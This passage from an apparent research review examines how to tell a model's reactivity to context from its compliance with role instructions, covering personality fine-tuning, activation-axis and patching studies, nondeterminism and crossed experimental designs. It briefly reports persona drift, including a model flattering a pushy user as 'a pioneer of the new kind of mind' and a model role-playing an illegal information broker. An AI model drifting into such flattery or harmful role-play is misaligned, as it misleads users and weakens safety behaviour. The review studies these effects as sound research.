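| Trained towards Feeling | Thinking | 66.3% |

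Adding the Thinking prompt to the unmodified model isolates the effect of the instruction, which was 4 points. Comparing the two versions without a prompt isolates the effect of training, which was 43 points. That difference can't come from following a personality prompt, because neither version was given one. When both versions had the Thinking prompt, a 12-point difference remained.

Prompts that agree with the training show whether an instruction strengthens a trained tendency. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.2 3B towards extroversion and another towards introversion, then had each bargain with buyers. Without a prompt, neither version ever walked away from a deal. When prompted to be introverted, the introverted version walked away every time, the unmodified model 84.0% of the time, and the extroverted version 11.7% of the time. The training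 had changed how the model responded to an instruction, which a test without one would have missed. Tendency and compliance therefore can't always be measured separately and added together.

The tasks covered interpreting short texts, making individual decisions such as choosing between lotteries, and taking part in exchanges such as responding to a film recommendation. When Llama 3.2 3B had to interpret indirect replies to yes-or-no questions, it called 23.9% of them unclear. This fell to 2.7% after Thinking training and rose to 72.4% after Feeling training. The other three models moved in the same directions, but Qwen2.5 7B changed only slightly, from 64.4% to 63.6% after Thinking training and to 67.1% after Feeling training.

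### How much of the tendency survived

Liu and colleagues report that the trained tendency kept its direction under an opposing prompt in 102 of 138 comparisons (73.9%). They counted the direction as kept unless the prompt moved the trained model to the other side of the unmodified model's usual rate. They acknowledge that a tendency can keep its direction and still become much weaker.

The count is generous for two other reasons. In 24 comparisons, training had not changed the rate, and these were counted as retained by convention. In another 47, the "opposing" prompt moved the unmodified model in the same direction as training had, so it didn't oppose the tendency. The prompt moved the unmodified model in the opposite direction in only 66 comparisons, and the tendency kept its direction in 31 of these (47%, calculated from the published tables).

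Some apparent reversals may have little to do with an opposing instruction. Feeling training made Llama 3.2 3B choose the riskier lottery 69.7% of the time, up from 54.5%, and the Thinking prompt then cut this to 24.4%. But in the unmodified model, the Thinking and Feeling prompts both cut risky choices to about 23%. The drop must come from something the prompts share, perhaps the mere presence of a personality instruction.

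Comparing trained and unmodified models under the same prompt gives a better measure of what training contributed, and the result is more favourable. In 50 comparisons, training alone moved the rate by at least 5 points. Under the opposing prompt, the trained model still differed from the unmodified one in the expected direction in 44 of these. In the other six, the prompt pushed both models to 0% or 100%, which left no room for a difference. The median difference was about 80% of its size without a prompt. It was almost unchanged for interpreting texts, but fell to 28% for individual decisions (all calculated from the tables). Several tasks are variants of one another, so the 50 results are not all independent.

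Questionnaire answers were much easier to override with a prompt. After Feeling training, Llama 3.2 3B gave the Feeling answer to 82.6% of 46 questions, but to only 10.9% when it also had a Thinking prompt. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the prompt had almost completely replaced the trained tendency, but the model's choices in other tasks still showed it.

### What else the training changed

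The training was meant to change a preference, but it also changed how often the models followed instructions. In a task that asked for only a single label, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B followed the format in 580 of 1,009 answers, the Thinking version in 819 and the Feeling version in 77. When the Feeling version broke the format, it was usually by adding an explanation. The Feeling version also appeared more uncertain, labelling 96.1% of the statements "uncertain" compared with 78.9% for the unmodified model. But among the 75 statements for which all three versions followed the format, the Feeling version used that label 37 times and the unmodified model 36 times. Liu and colleagues caution that this small subset doesn't show that formatting caused the difference.

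A preference for one answer letter might explain part of the lottery result too. Meyer and colleagues warned that such a preference can look like a taste for risk. After Feeling training, Llama 3.2 3B chose option B in 91.5% of lotteries, up from 58.4%.

Changes in ability are a less likely explanation. Of 24 changes in accuracy on standard tests of knowledge, reading and arithmetic, 22 were below 1.2 percentage points. The arithmetic results are weaker evidence for Llama 3.2 3B, because the scoring accepted any answer containing the correct number. When only the final number counted, the Thinking version scored 35.0% and the Feeling version 13.1%. That gap might reflect where the models put their answers rather than how well they calculate.

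These experiments test the effect of training more cleanly than Jeong's comparison of Llama before and after instruction tuning, because the prompts stayed the same. They show that a tendency stored in a model's weights can persist despite a contrary instruction. But the researchers put that tendency there, so the experiments don't show how strong an ordinary model's existing tendencies are.

Most of the tests also compared training with instructions, not with context. One exception used pairs of lottery questions that differed only in whether the prompt stated each option's expected payoff (its average winnings). Nothing told the model to use these figures. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding them changed 82.5% of the Thinking version's choices and 50.0% of the Feeling version's. The Thinking version's choices changed more often in all four models.

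Training therefore seems to have changed reactivity, although the Thinking version may have been better at recognising useful information. The figures save the model a calculation, which is a legitimate reason to change an answer, and printing them may also suggest that the model should choose the larger one.

### Finding the assistant inside a model

The second approach examines a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process each word. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to measure how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had moved from their default character as a helpful assistant.

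The researchers wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They did the same for the default assistant, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

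The Assistant Axis is a model's average activations as the default assistant minus its average activations in the roles it had fully adopted. To place a new answer on the axis, the researchers multiply the answer's averaged activations by the corresponding numbers in the axis and add up the results. A higher total means the activity is more like the default assistant's and less like role-play.

The researchers also looked for the direction in which the roles differed most, without using the default assistant. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a similarity of more than 0.71 to the Assistant Axis, on a scale where 1 means identical. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard were near the other. This makes it less likely that the axis is an accident of how the researchers defined it.

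The axis is still a partial measure. The main differences between roles together explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects things like an answer's subject and grammar.

### Moving away without a role

Lu and colleagues also recorded conversations in which the tested models started with no system prompt or assigned role. Three other models played the users, producing 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

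Some of the messages that moved them contained instructions. Some users demanded a description of the model's experiences or asked it to write in a particular voice, which is close to assigning a role. Others accused the model of hiding behind its training, which at least implies that it should stop. Emotional disclosure comes closest to changing only the context. One user recalled a pottery class in which their hands had shaken badly, and the quoted part of the message contains no request, but a model could reasonably infer that the user wanted comfort.

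A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message, although the term "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The meaning of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The larger figures are probably partly due to the mixture of subjects, since messages about code and messages about grief are easy to tell apart. Even so, the pattern fits reactivity better than it fits a model slowly forgetting its role.

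One conversation resembled Jeong's opinion-pressure test. The user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern-matching program and rejected its cautious replies. Qwen's activity moved steadily away from the assistant's end, and it eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Nobody had instructed Qwen to play a role, but the user had made the desired answer obvious.

Explicit role instructions can shift a model's internal activity immediately. When the opening message told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal financial information, its activity started far from the assistant's normal range. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for practical explanations brought it back. By the end, its activity was within the normal range, and Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

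These results don't show whether role instructions generally have a larger effect than context. The role prompts and the emotional conversations involved different questions, so their distances along the axis can't be compared directly. The type of role also matters. When told to be a debugger, Qwen still gave its own name and described itself as a language model. A professional role such as a doctor might therefore move a model less than a distressed user does, even though only the role is an instruction.

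A model's position on the axis also affects how readily it takes on a role. Lu and colleagues changed the position directly by adding numbers to the activations, a technique called steering. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant's end, the debugger it was playing introduced himself as Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. A conversation that moves a model in the same direction might make it more willing to accept a later role instruction, so reactivity would increase compliance, but the experiment didn't test this.

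Following a role and following other instructions may be partly separate inside a model. The researchers stopped activations from moving too far from the assistant's end, which reduced harmful answers to role-based prompts by nearly 60%. This didn't lower the models' combined score on four benchmarks, including one that tests whether they follow precise instructions. If role-taking were simply general obedience, restricting it should have made the models worse at following those instructions too.

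### Tracing a single word

A distance along an axis doesn't show which parts of a model produced the change. Poonia and Jain (2025) investigated this in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, with prompts that differed by only one identity word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They used three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 14,024 multiple-choice questions.

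The researchers used activation patching to find which components carried an identity's effect. They chose questions that a model answered correctly under one identity and incorrectly under the other. They then ran the prompt that led to the wrong answer, but replaced one component's activations with those recorded from the successful run. If this made the correct answer more likely relative to the alternatives, that component had carried some of the effect.

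Some of the early processing layers and the middle attention layers, which pass information between words, had the largest effects. Replacing the activity of the first processing layer at the identity word alone had almost the same effect as replacing it at every word. But the early layers didn't influence the answer directly. Poonia and Jain conclude that these layers add meaning to the identity word, and that the middle attention layers then use that meaning to influence the answer.

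The overall effect on performance was small. Across the questions, the model gave the correct answer a probability 0.27 percentage points lower under negative identities than under positive ones. The patching results come from questions where the identity changed the model's answer, so they show how the effect arises in those cases but not how common they are.

The system prompt told the model to answer as a particular student, so every identity was also a role instruction. The same early layers might add the same meaning to "good" if the prompt only mentioned that a good student had sent the question. Locating where a model processes the word doesn't show whether it treats the word as an instruction or as information.

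### Similar answers and similar activity

A model might write nearly the same advice about staff turnover whether the prompt says "Act as a doctor" or "This comes from a hospital." Its internal activity might also be the same in both cases, or the model might reach the same words in different ways. A search found no study that directly compares the two cases.

*Many Are My Names* found that the internal features active when Gemma 3 4B played assigned characters overlapped with those of its default assistant, so a role instruction doesn't seem to switch the model into a wholly separate state. In the study's only other setting, the model wrote a story about a character, which isn't the same kind of context change as the hospital one.

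*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* examines how models respond to hints about the user in a conversation. The more a hint changed the activity in certain layers, the more the model adapted its answers to the user. In one set of tests on Qwen3-8B, removing the relevant pattern of activity reduced this adaptation up to 9.2 times as much as telling the model to ignore demographics did. In a Mistral model, that instruction sometimes made the answers follow the hint more closely.

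If the models had adapted only in response to an implied request from the user, an explicit instruction to stop should have worked well. The instruction had limited success, which is some evidence that context can affect a model in other ways too. It could also mean that these models are bad at following that kind of instruction.

Comparing activity directly would require choosing carefully when to measure it. Lu and colleagues averaged activity over the words of an answer. A model processes its own earlier words as it writes, so two answers with similar wording will produce similar activity partly because of the wording. In one of their checks, the base version of Gemma processed answers written by the instruction-tuned version, and the averages for each role were almost identical in the two models (a similarity above 0.99). Measuring activity just before the answer begins would avoid this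 problem.

A match on a single axis would also be weak evidence. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

Even if all the activity matched, the cause would still be unknown. The model might have treated the mention of a hospital as an instruction to answer like a doctor, or the instruction might have worked mainly by bringing medicine into the conversation, as the mention did. Either process could produce the same activity and the same advice.

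## What the designs share and what a decisive test would need

Researchers can't yet tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a mention of a hospital as an instruction, so separating reactivity from compliance still depends mainly on how they design their prompts. Each experiment so far has dealt with part of the problem. In the table, "both arms" means an experiment used both a role instruction and a context change on the same tasks.

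| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Both arms on the same tasks? | Measure of change | Remaining rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong, reactivity test | Wording, setting, gain or loss, observer | Question, default system prompt | No, context only | Length of answers, in the published scores | Unstable output, implied requests |
| *Agora-12*, persona swap | Persona, along with its orders | Starting position | No, role only | Survival rate | Either obedience or sensitivity |
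| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | Role phrase | Request and checkable rules | No, role only | Rules met, depth of answer | The role also introduces a setting |
| Zheng and colleagues | Role of the model or of its audience | Exam questions | Yes | Accuracy | Changes that cancel out, implied requests |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect or named race | Meaning of the text, in the paired tests | No, context only | Probabilities of adjectives and verdicts | Other differences in style |
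| Tonneau and colleagues | Type of cue to identity | Question | No, context only | Shift from the answer without a cue | Reading difficulty |
| Bose | Experiment's name, materials, persona | Structure of the task | Partly, because the name may be an instruction | Rate of the textbook response | Prompts that describe the outcome |
| Liu and colleagues | Training, personality prompt | Task and answer format | Mostly role only | Rates of each choice | Side effects of training |
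| Abdelnabi and Salem | Real or fictitious institution, test awareness | Harmful request | No, context only | Share of requests obeyed | A fictitious target makes harm less likely |
| Lu and colleagues | Assigned roles, ordinary conversations | Questions, for the roles only | No, different questions | Position of internal activity | Different subject matter |

Zheng and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison of the two arms, but recorded only whether the answers were right. Bose crossed his persona sentences with the name of the experiment and repeated each condition with 20 random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers could vary. A better test could combine the two designs, using prompts more clearly either instructions or context. It would also need a noise floor, which Jeong's reactivity test lacks.

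### Why temperature zero is not enough

Jeong set the temperature to zero to keep randomness out of the reactivity scores. This should make the same prompt produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answers sometimes differ.

The reason is that a computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning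 Buy?* (2026) notes that such differences occur both in live services and in offline runs.

Most of these rounding differences are harmless, but they matter when two candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 50% and "have" 44%. In the other, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that word on.

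Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size, and measured how much the length of each answer varied. With a common 16-bit number format, the average standard deviation was about 120 tokens on two sets of maths problems for Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of Jeong's models, and more than 9,000 tokens on the harder set for a reasoning model based on Qwen. With 32-bit numbers, the variation fell to zero on the harder set and nearly disappeared on the other.

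Since Jeong's published reactivity scores match the length delta, variation of this kind would count as reactivity. But Jeong ran the models locally, one condition at a time, so the hardware and batch size probably stayed constant, and repeating a prompt may well have produced identical answers. Even when the batch changes, the text often stays the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B in five batch conditions, and only a batch of eight produced a different answer, from the 58th token onwards. A single prompt can't show how often this happens.

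Even a noise floor of zero wouldn't solve Jeong's problem, because a harmless change to the prompt can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Software can force identical results whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave the same output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced speed by roughly 60%. That helps other researchers reproduce a result, but it only fixes which token the model picks in each near-tie for a given prompt.

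Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero when resources allow. This also helps a reactivity test by showing the range of answers a model might give to each prompt.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose an experimenter collects several answers to the hospital version of a question and several to the boardroom version. Corrected reactivity is the mean distance between answers in the two contexts, minus the mean distance between repeated answers in the same context:

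R = D(h, b) − ½ [D(h, h) + D(b, b)]

Here h is the hospital prompt and b is the boardroom prompt. D(h, b) is the mean distance over all pairs of one hospital answer and one boardroom answer. D(h, h) is the mean distance between different runs of the hospital prompt, and D(b, b) is the same for the boardroom prompt. The noise floor is the average of D(h, h) and D(b, b). The distance can be any score that is 0 for identical answers, such as the length delta. The experimenter calculates R for each question and then averages over the questions.

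If a model writes either 200 or 300 words at random, whatever the setting, half of all pairs of answers will differ in length, with a delta of 0.33. The average delta between settings will therefore be about 0.17. That is close to the 0.16 that Jeong published for Llama 3.1, though nothing shows that Llama's score arose this way. The average delta between two runs of the same prompt will also be about 0.17, so the corrected reactivity will be zero.

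Subtracting the noise can mislead when the noise is very high. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied a similar correction to 25 judges, which are models that grade other models' output. Each judge assessed the same items under two differently worded instructions, and the identical prompt was also repeated to measure how consistent its answers were. On one task, rating how well a summary holds together, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating when the prompt was repeated but did so in only 66.8% of cases when it was reworded, a corrected loss of about 33 points. A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating in 62.8% of cases after a rewording and 63.0% after an identical repeat, so its corrected loss was almost zero.

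DeepSeek's smaller loss of consistency doesn't show that it is the steadier judge, because it had so little consistency to begin with. Bellibatlu and colleagues report results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, but don't interpret them. A reactivity test needs a similar cutoff. The base version of Llama 3.1, which has the highest reactivity in Jeong's table, might have a corrected score near zero because its answers are erratic, not because it is anchored.

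### Crossing context with instruction

The fuller design asks each question in two settings and under three kinds of instruction, which makes six prompts.

| Instruction | Hospital | Boardroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | "This comes from a hospital." | "This comes from a boardroom." |
| Act as | The same remark, then "Act as a hospital director." | The same remark, then "Act as a company director." |
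| Regardless of setting | The same remark, then "Give advice that suits any employer." | The same remark, then "Give advice that suits any employer." |

The remark about the setting appears in every prompt, so the first two rows differ only in the instruction. In each row, the experimenter compares the hospital answers with the boardroom answers.

Models A and B from the first hospital example illustrate this. All the numbers here are invented, and the noise floor is 0.04 throughout. A real experiment would need to measure the noise floor separately in each row, because a role might make a model's answers more or less varied.

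| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift under "act as" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Corrected | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shift under context alone | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Corrected | 0.01 | 0.26 |

In the "act as" row, both models write different answers for the two settings when given a role, so this row gives no reason to call either one more reactive. In the context row, B's answers shift well beyond the noise floor and A's hardly shift, which is a reason to call B more reactive. An experimenter could say that B reacts to the setting without an explicit instruction, though B may have inferred an implied request.

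Subtracting one row from the other shows that the instruction added 0.35 to A's shift and 0.10 to B's. This doesn't establish that A is the more compliant model, because B may have followed the role just as well without moving much further from its starting point. To measure compliance, the experimenter has to check whether the answer did what the instruction asked, for example whether it speaks as a director.

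Subtracting also creates a spurious correlation. If compliance is the shift under "act as" minus the shift under context, a larger context shift automatically lowers the compliance score. Even if the two shifts were uncorrelated across models and equally spread out, compliance would correlate with the context shift at −0.71. Someone who calculated compliance this way could wrongly conclude that more reactive models are less compliant.

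The third row tests whether a model can suppress its reaction when instructed. Suppose B's corrected shift falls from 0.26 to 0.02 when the prompt asks for advice that suits any employer. That would show that an instruction can suppress the shift, but not that an instruction, stated or implied, had produced it. For example, the word "hospital" could make words about nurses more likely by association, and the later instruction could make them less likely.

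Liu and colleagues provide a real case of a prompt largely suppressing a tendency known to come from training. Feeling training made Llama 3.2 3B choose the less-tested machine much less often, and a Thinking prompt then brought its choices most of the way back to the unmodified model's rate.

If B's shift stayed at 0.26, the result would be more informative, provided that B reliably followed other instructions of similar difficulty. A model that acts only to satisfy the user should follow a stated wish over a guess about an unstated one. Adding any instruction could affect the result, so it would help to include, as a control, an equally long instruction unrelated to settings, such as a request for plain English.

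Where the instruction appears also matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, when the conflicting instructions sat inside realistic documents, models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 configurations. The documents didn't always weaken the operator's instruction. They strengthened it in 5 of 10 configurations of the Qwen 3 models, which mostly ignored the instruction when it appeared without a document. To balance the effect of order, a crossed design should put the instruction before the remark about the setting in half of the prompts and after it in the other half.

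A tighter comparison would keep the words the same and change only how they are labelled. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) puts different labels, such as "Example:", before the same false statement and keeps the answer options, position and final instruction fixed. A reactivity test could put either "Background:" or "Instruction:" before the words "hospital setting". If the answers shifted much more under "Instruction:", the mention of a hospital could not easily explain the extra shift, since both prompts contain it.

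### Which differences the score picks up

Two answers can differ widely on one measure and not at all on another. For example, a model might tell the hospital, "Raise pay before hiring more staff," and tell the boardroom, "Hire more staff before raising pay." Both answers have six words, so the length delta is zero, and a program that ignores word endings would find identical keywords. An embedding score might also be small because both sentences concern pay and hiring. But the second answer reverses the priorities, and a judge asked which step comes first should notice. If the model had given the same advice in different words, the keyword score could be high and the judge's score zero.

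In Jeong's data, the correlation between reactivity and one of the compliance scores changes sign depending on whether the measure is length or keywords. An experimenter should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results and report the others alongside it.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt formats, which differed in the wording of the instruction and the style of the answer options. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the formats under a conventional method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 0.28, and it fell to 0.005 when a judge read the model's written answers instead. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more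 consistent, raising the average correlation between formats from 0.30 to 0.92.

(The paper also says that Gemma 2's accuracy varied by 0.17 under the judge. With a standard deviation of 0.005, twelve values can't be more than about 0.024 apart, so the intended figure may have been 0.017.)

The improvement was smaller on a harder set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A judge was not always necessary, since for maths problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings almost as steady as the judge's.

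Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are less sensitive to prompt format than earlier research suggested. Their evidence supports this well for average accuracy, but their own human check is compatible with more reactivity. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were right in all 12 formats or wrong in all 12. For the other 27%, the answers were right in some formats and wrong in others. Average accuracy hides such changes, as it did in the role experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

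A judge's ratings can also depend on how its own instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, rewording the judges' instructions reduced their agreement on all four tasks, even after the correction for noise. The average loss was 18 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5, but 3 to 6 points when they chose between two answers or labelled a statement true or false. The five-point scale can't fully explain this difference, because the summary task still had the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its ratings to two categories.

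For the staff turnover question, asking a judge something specific, such as whether two answers recommend the same first step, would be safer than asking for a general similarity rating. Where possible, the experimenter should remove words that reveal the setting, because a judge that sees "nurses" in one answer and "directors" in the other may exaggerate the difference in advice. People should also check a sample of the judgements, and the judge should go through the same repeat test as the model.

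### Questions and wordings

A single sentence about a hospital can't represent hospitals in general, since its effect may come from one word or from where the sentence appears in the prompt. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) tested the same adjectives in a plain instruction and in a request to adopt a persona. The persona version reversed the direction of the effect in 9 of 25 combinations of adjective and model. Moving the plain instruction to the end of the prompt tended to enlarge the effect, which more than tripled for "sarcastic" in Llama 3 70B. Bose cites Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models, where the choice of wording contributed more uncertainty than chance did for most of the biases. Testing three or more wordings of each context would show whether a result depends on one of them.

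Some pairs of remarks should differ only in ways irrelevant to the question. For example, the remark in one prompt could place the sender on the third floor of an office building, and the remark in the other on the fourth. The distance between the answers is a second noise floor, which includes the effect of changing any word at all. Suppose B's answers shifted by 0.30 between the hospital and the boardroom, but by 0.22 between the third and fourth floors. Most of the 0.30 shift would have little to do with hospitals, even though B's answers to a repeated prompt differed by only 0.04.

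The questions should also vary. Some should have the same right answer in every setting, so that a good model has no reason to adapt, and others can be open requests for advice. The experimenter should ask every question in every condition and compare the conditions within each question. That way, questions that always get long, variable answers can't make one condition look more reactive than another.

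The number of questions needed depends on how much the corrected shift varies from question to question. If its standard deviation were 0.15 (an invented but plausible figure), 100 questions would give a standard error of 0.015. Model A's corrected shift of 0.01 would then have a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.04, which would justify saying that A reacts very little, if at all. With 15 questions, the interval would be about −0.07 to 0.09, and A might be noticeably reactive. Model B's shift of 0.26 would be clearly above zero in both cases, so a small test can detect a strong reaction but can't show that a model barely reacts.

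Different runs and wordings of one question don't count as extra questions, because they tend to share its peculiarities. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions. They also calculated the smallest effect that each result could reliably have detected. In 36 of the 87 results they were willing to interpret, the estimate was below that size, and they rightly call those results uninformative instead of treating them as zero.

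### How many models a correlation needs

Asking more questions makes each model's score more precise, but finding out whether reactive models are also compliant requires comparing many models, and nine give a very wide interval. The table shows 95% intervals for observed correlations of zero and −0.37, the value recalculated from Jeong's tables. The intervals are calculated by the method used earlier for Jeong's results.

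| Number of models | Observed correlation of 0 | Observed correlation of −0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.66 to 0.66 | −0.83 to 0.39 |
| 30 | −0.36 to 0.36 | −0.64 to −0.01 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.53 to −0.19 |

With 30 models, a correlation of −0.37 would only just be distinguishable from zero. With 100, an observed correlation of zero would rule out a strong or moderate relationship, but a weak one would still be possible.

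Those intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from the same company often share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from one developer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this dependence, their standard errors grew by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63, and two of their four tasks no longer showed an effect clearly above their threshold. If the same factor applied to correlations, 100 models would provide about as much information as 38 to 53 independent ones. Adding new model families would therefore help more than adding new versions of Llama.

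Noisy scores cause a different problem. They pull a correlation towards zero, which makes two tendencies look independent. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation were 0.60, and the reliabilities were 0.5 for compliance and 0.7 for reactivity, the expected measured correlation would be 0.60 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. A compliance score from ten conversations per model could easily be that unreliable. To claim independence, an experimenter has to report the reliability of both scores, which can be estimated by scoring each model twice on separate halves of the questions.

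A test on this scale would be large but practical. Each question would need the six prompts from the crossed design and two with irrelevant remarks. With 100 questions, three wordings and five runs of each, a model would give 12,000 answers, compared with about 193 runs per model in Jeong's whole study. For 100 models, the total would be 1.2 million. Zheng and colleagues collected more answers than that from a single model, but those were short answers to multiple-choice questions, while the answers in this test would be several paragraphs long.
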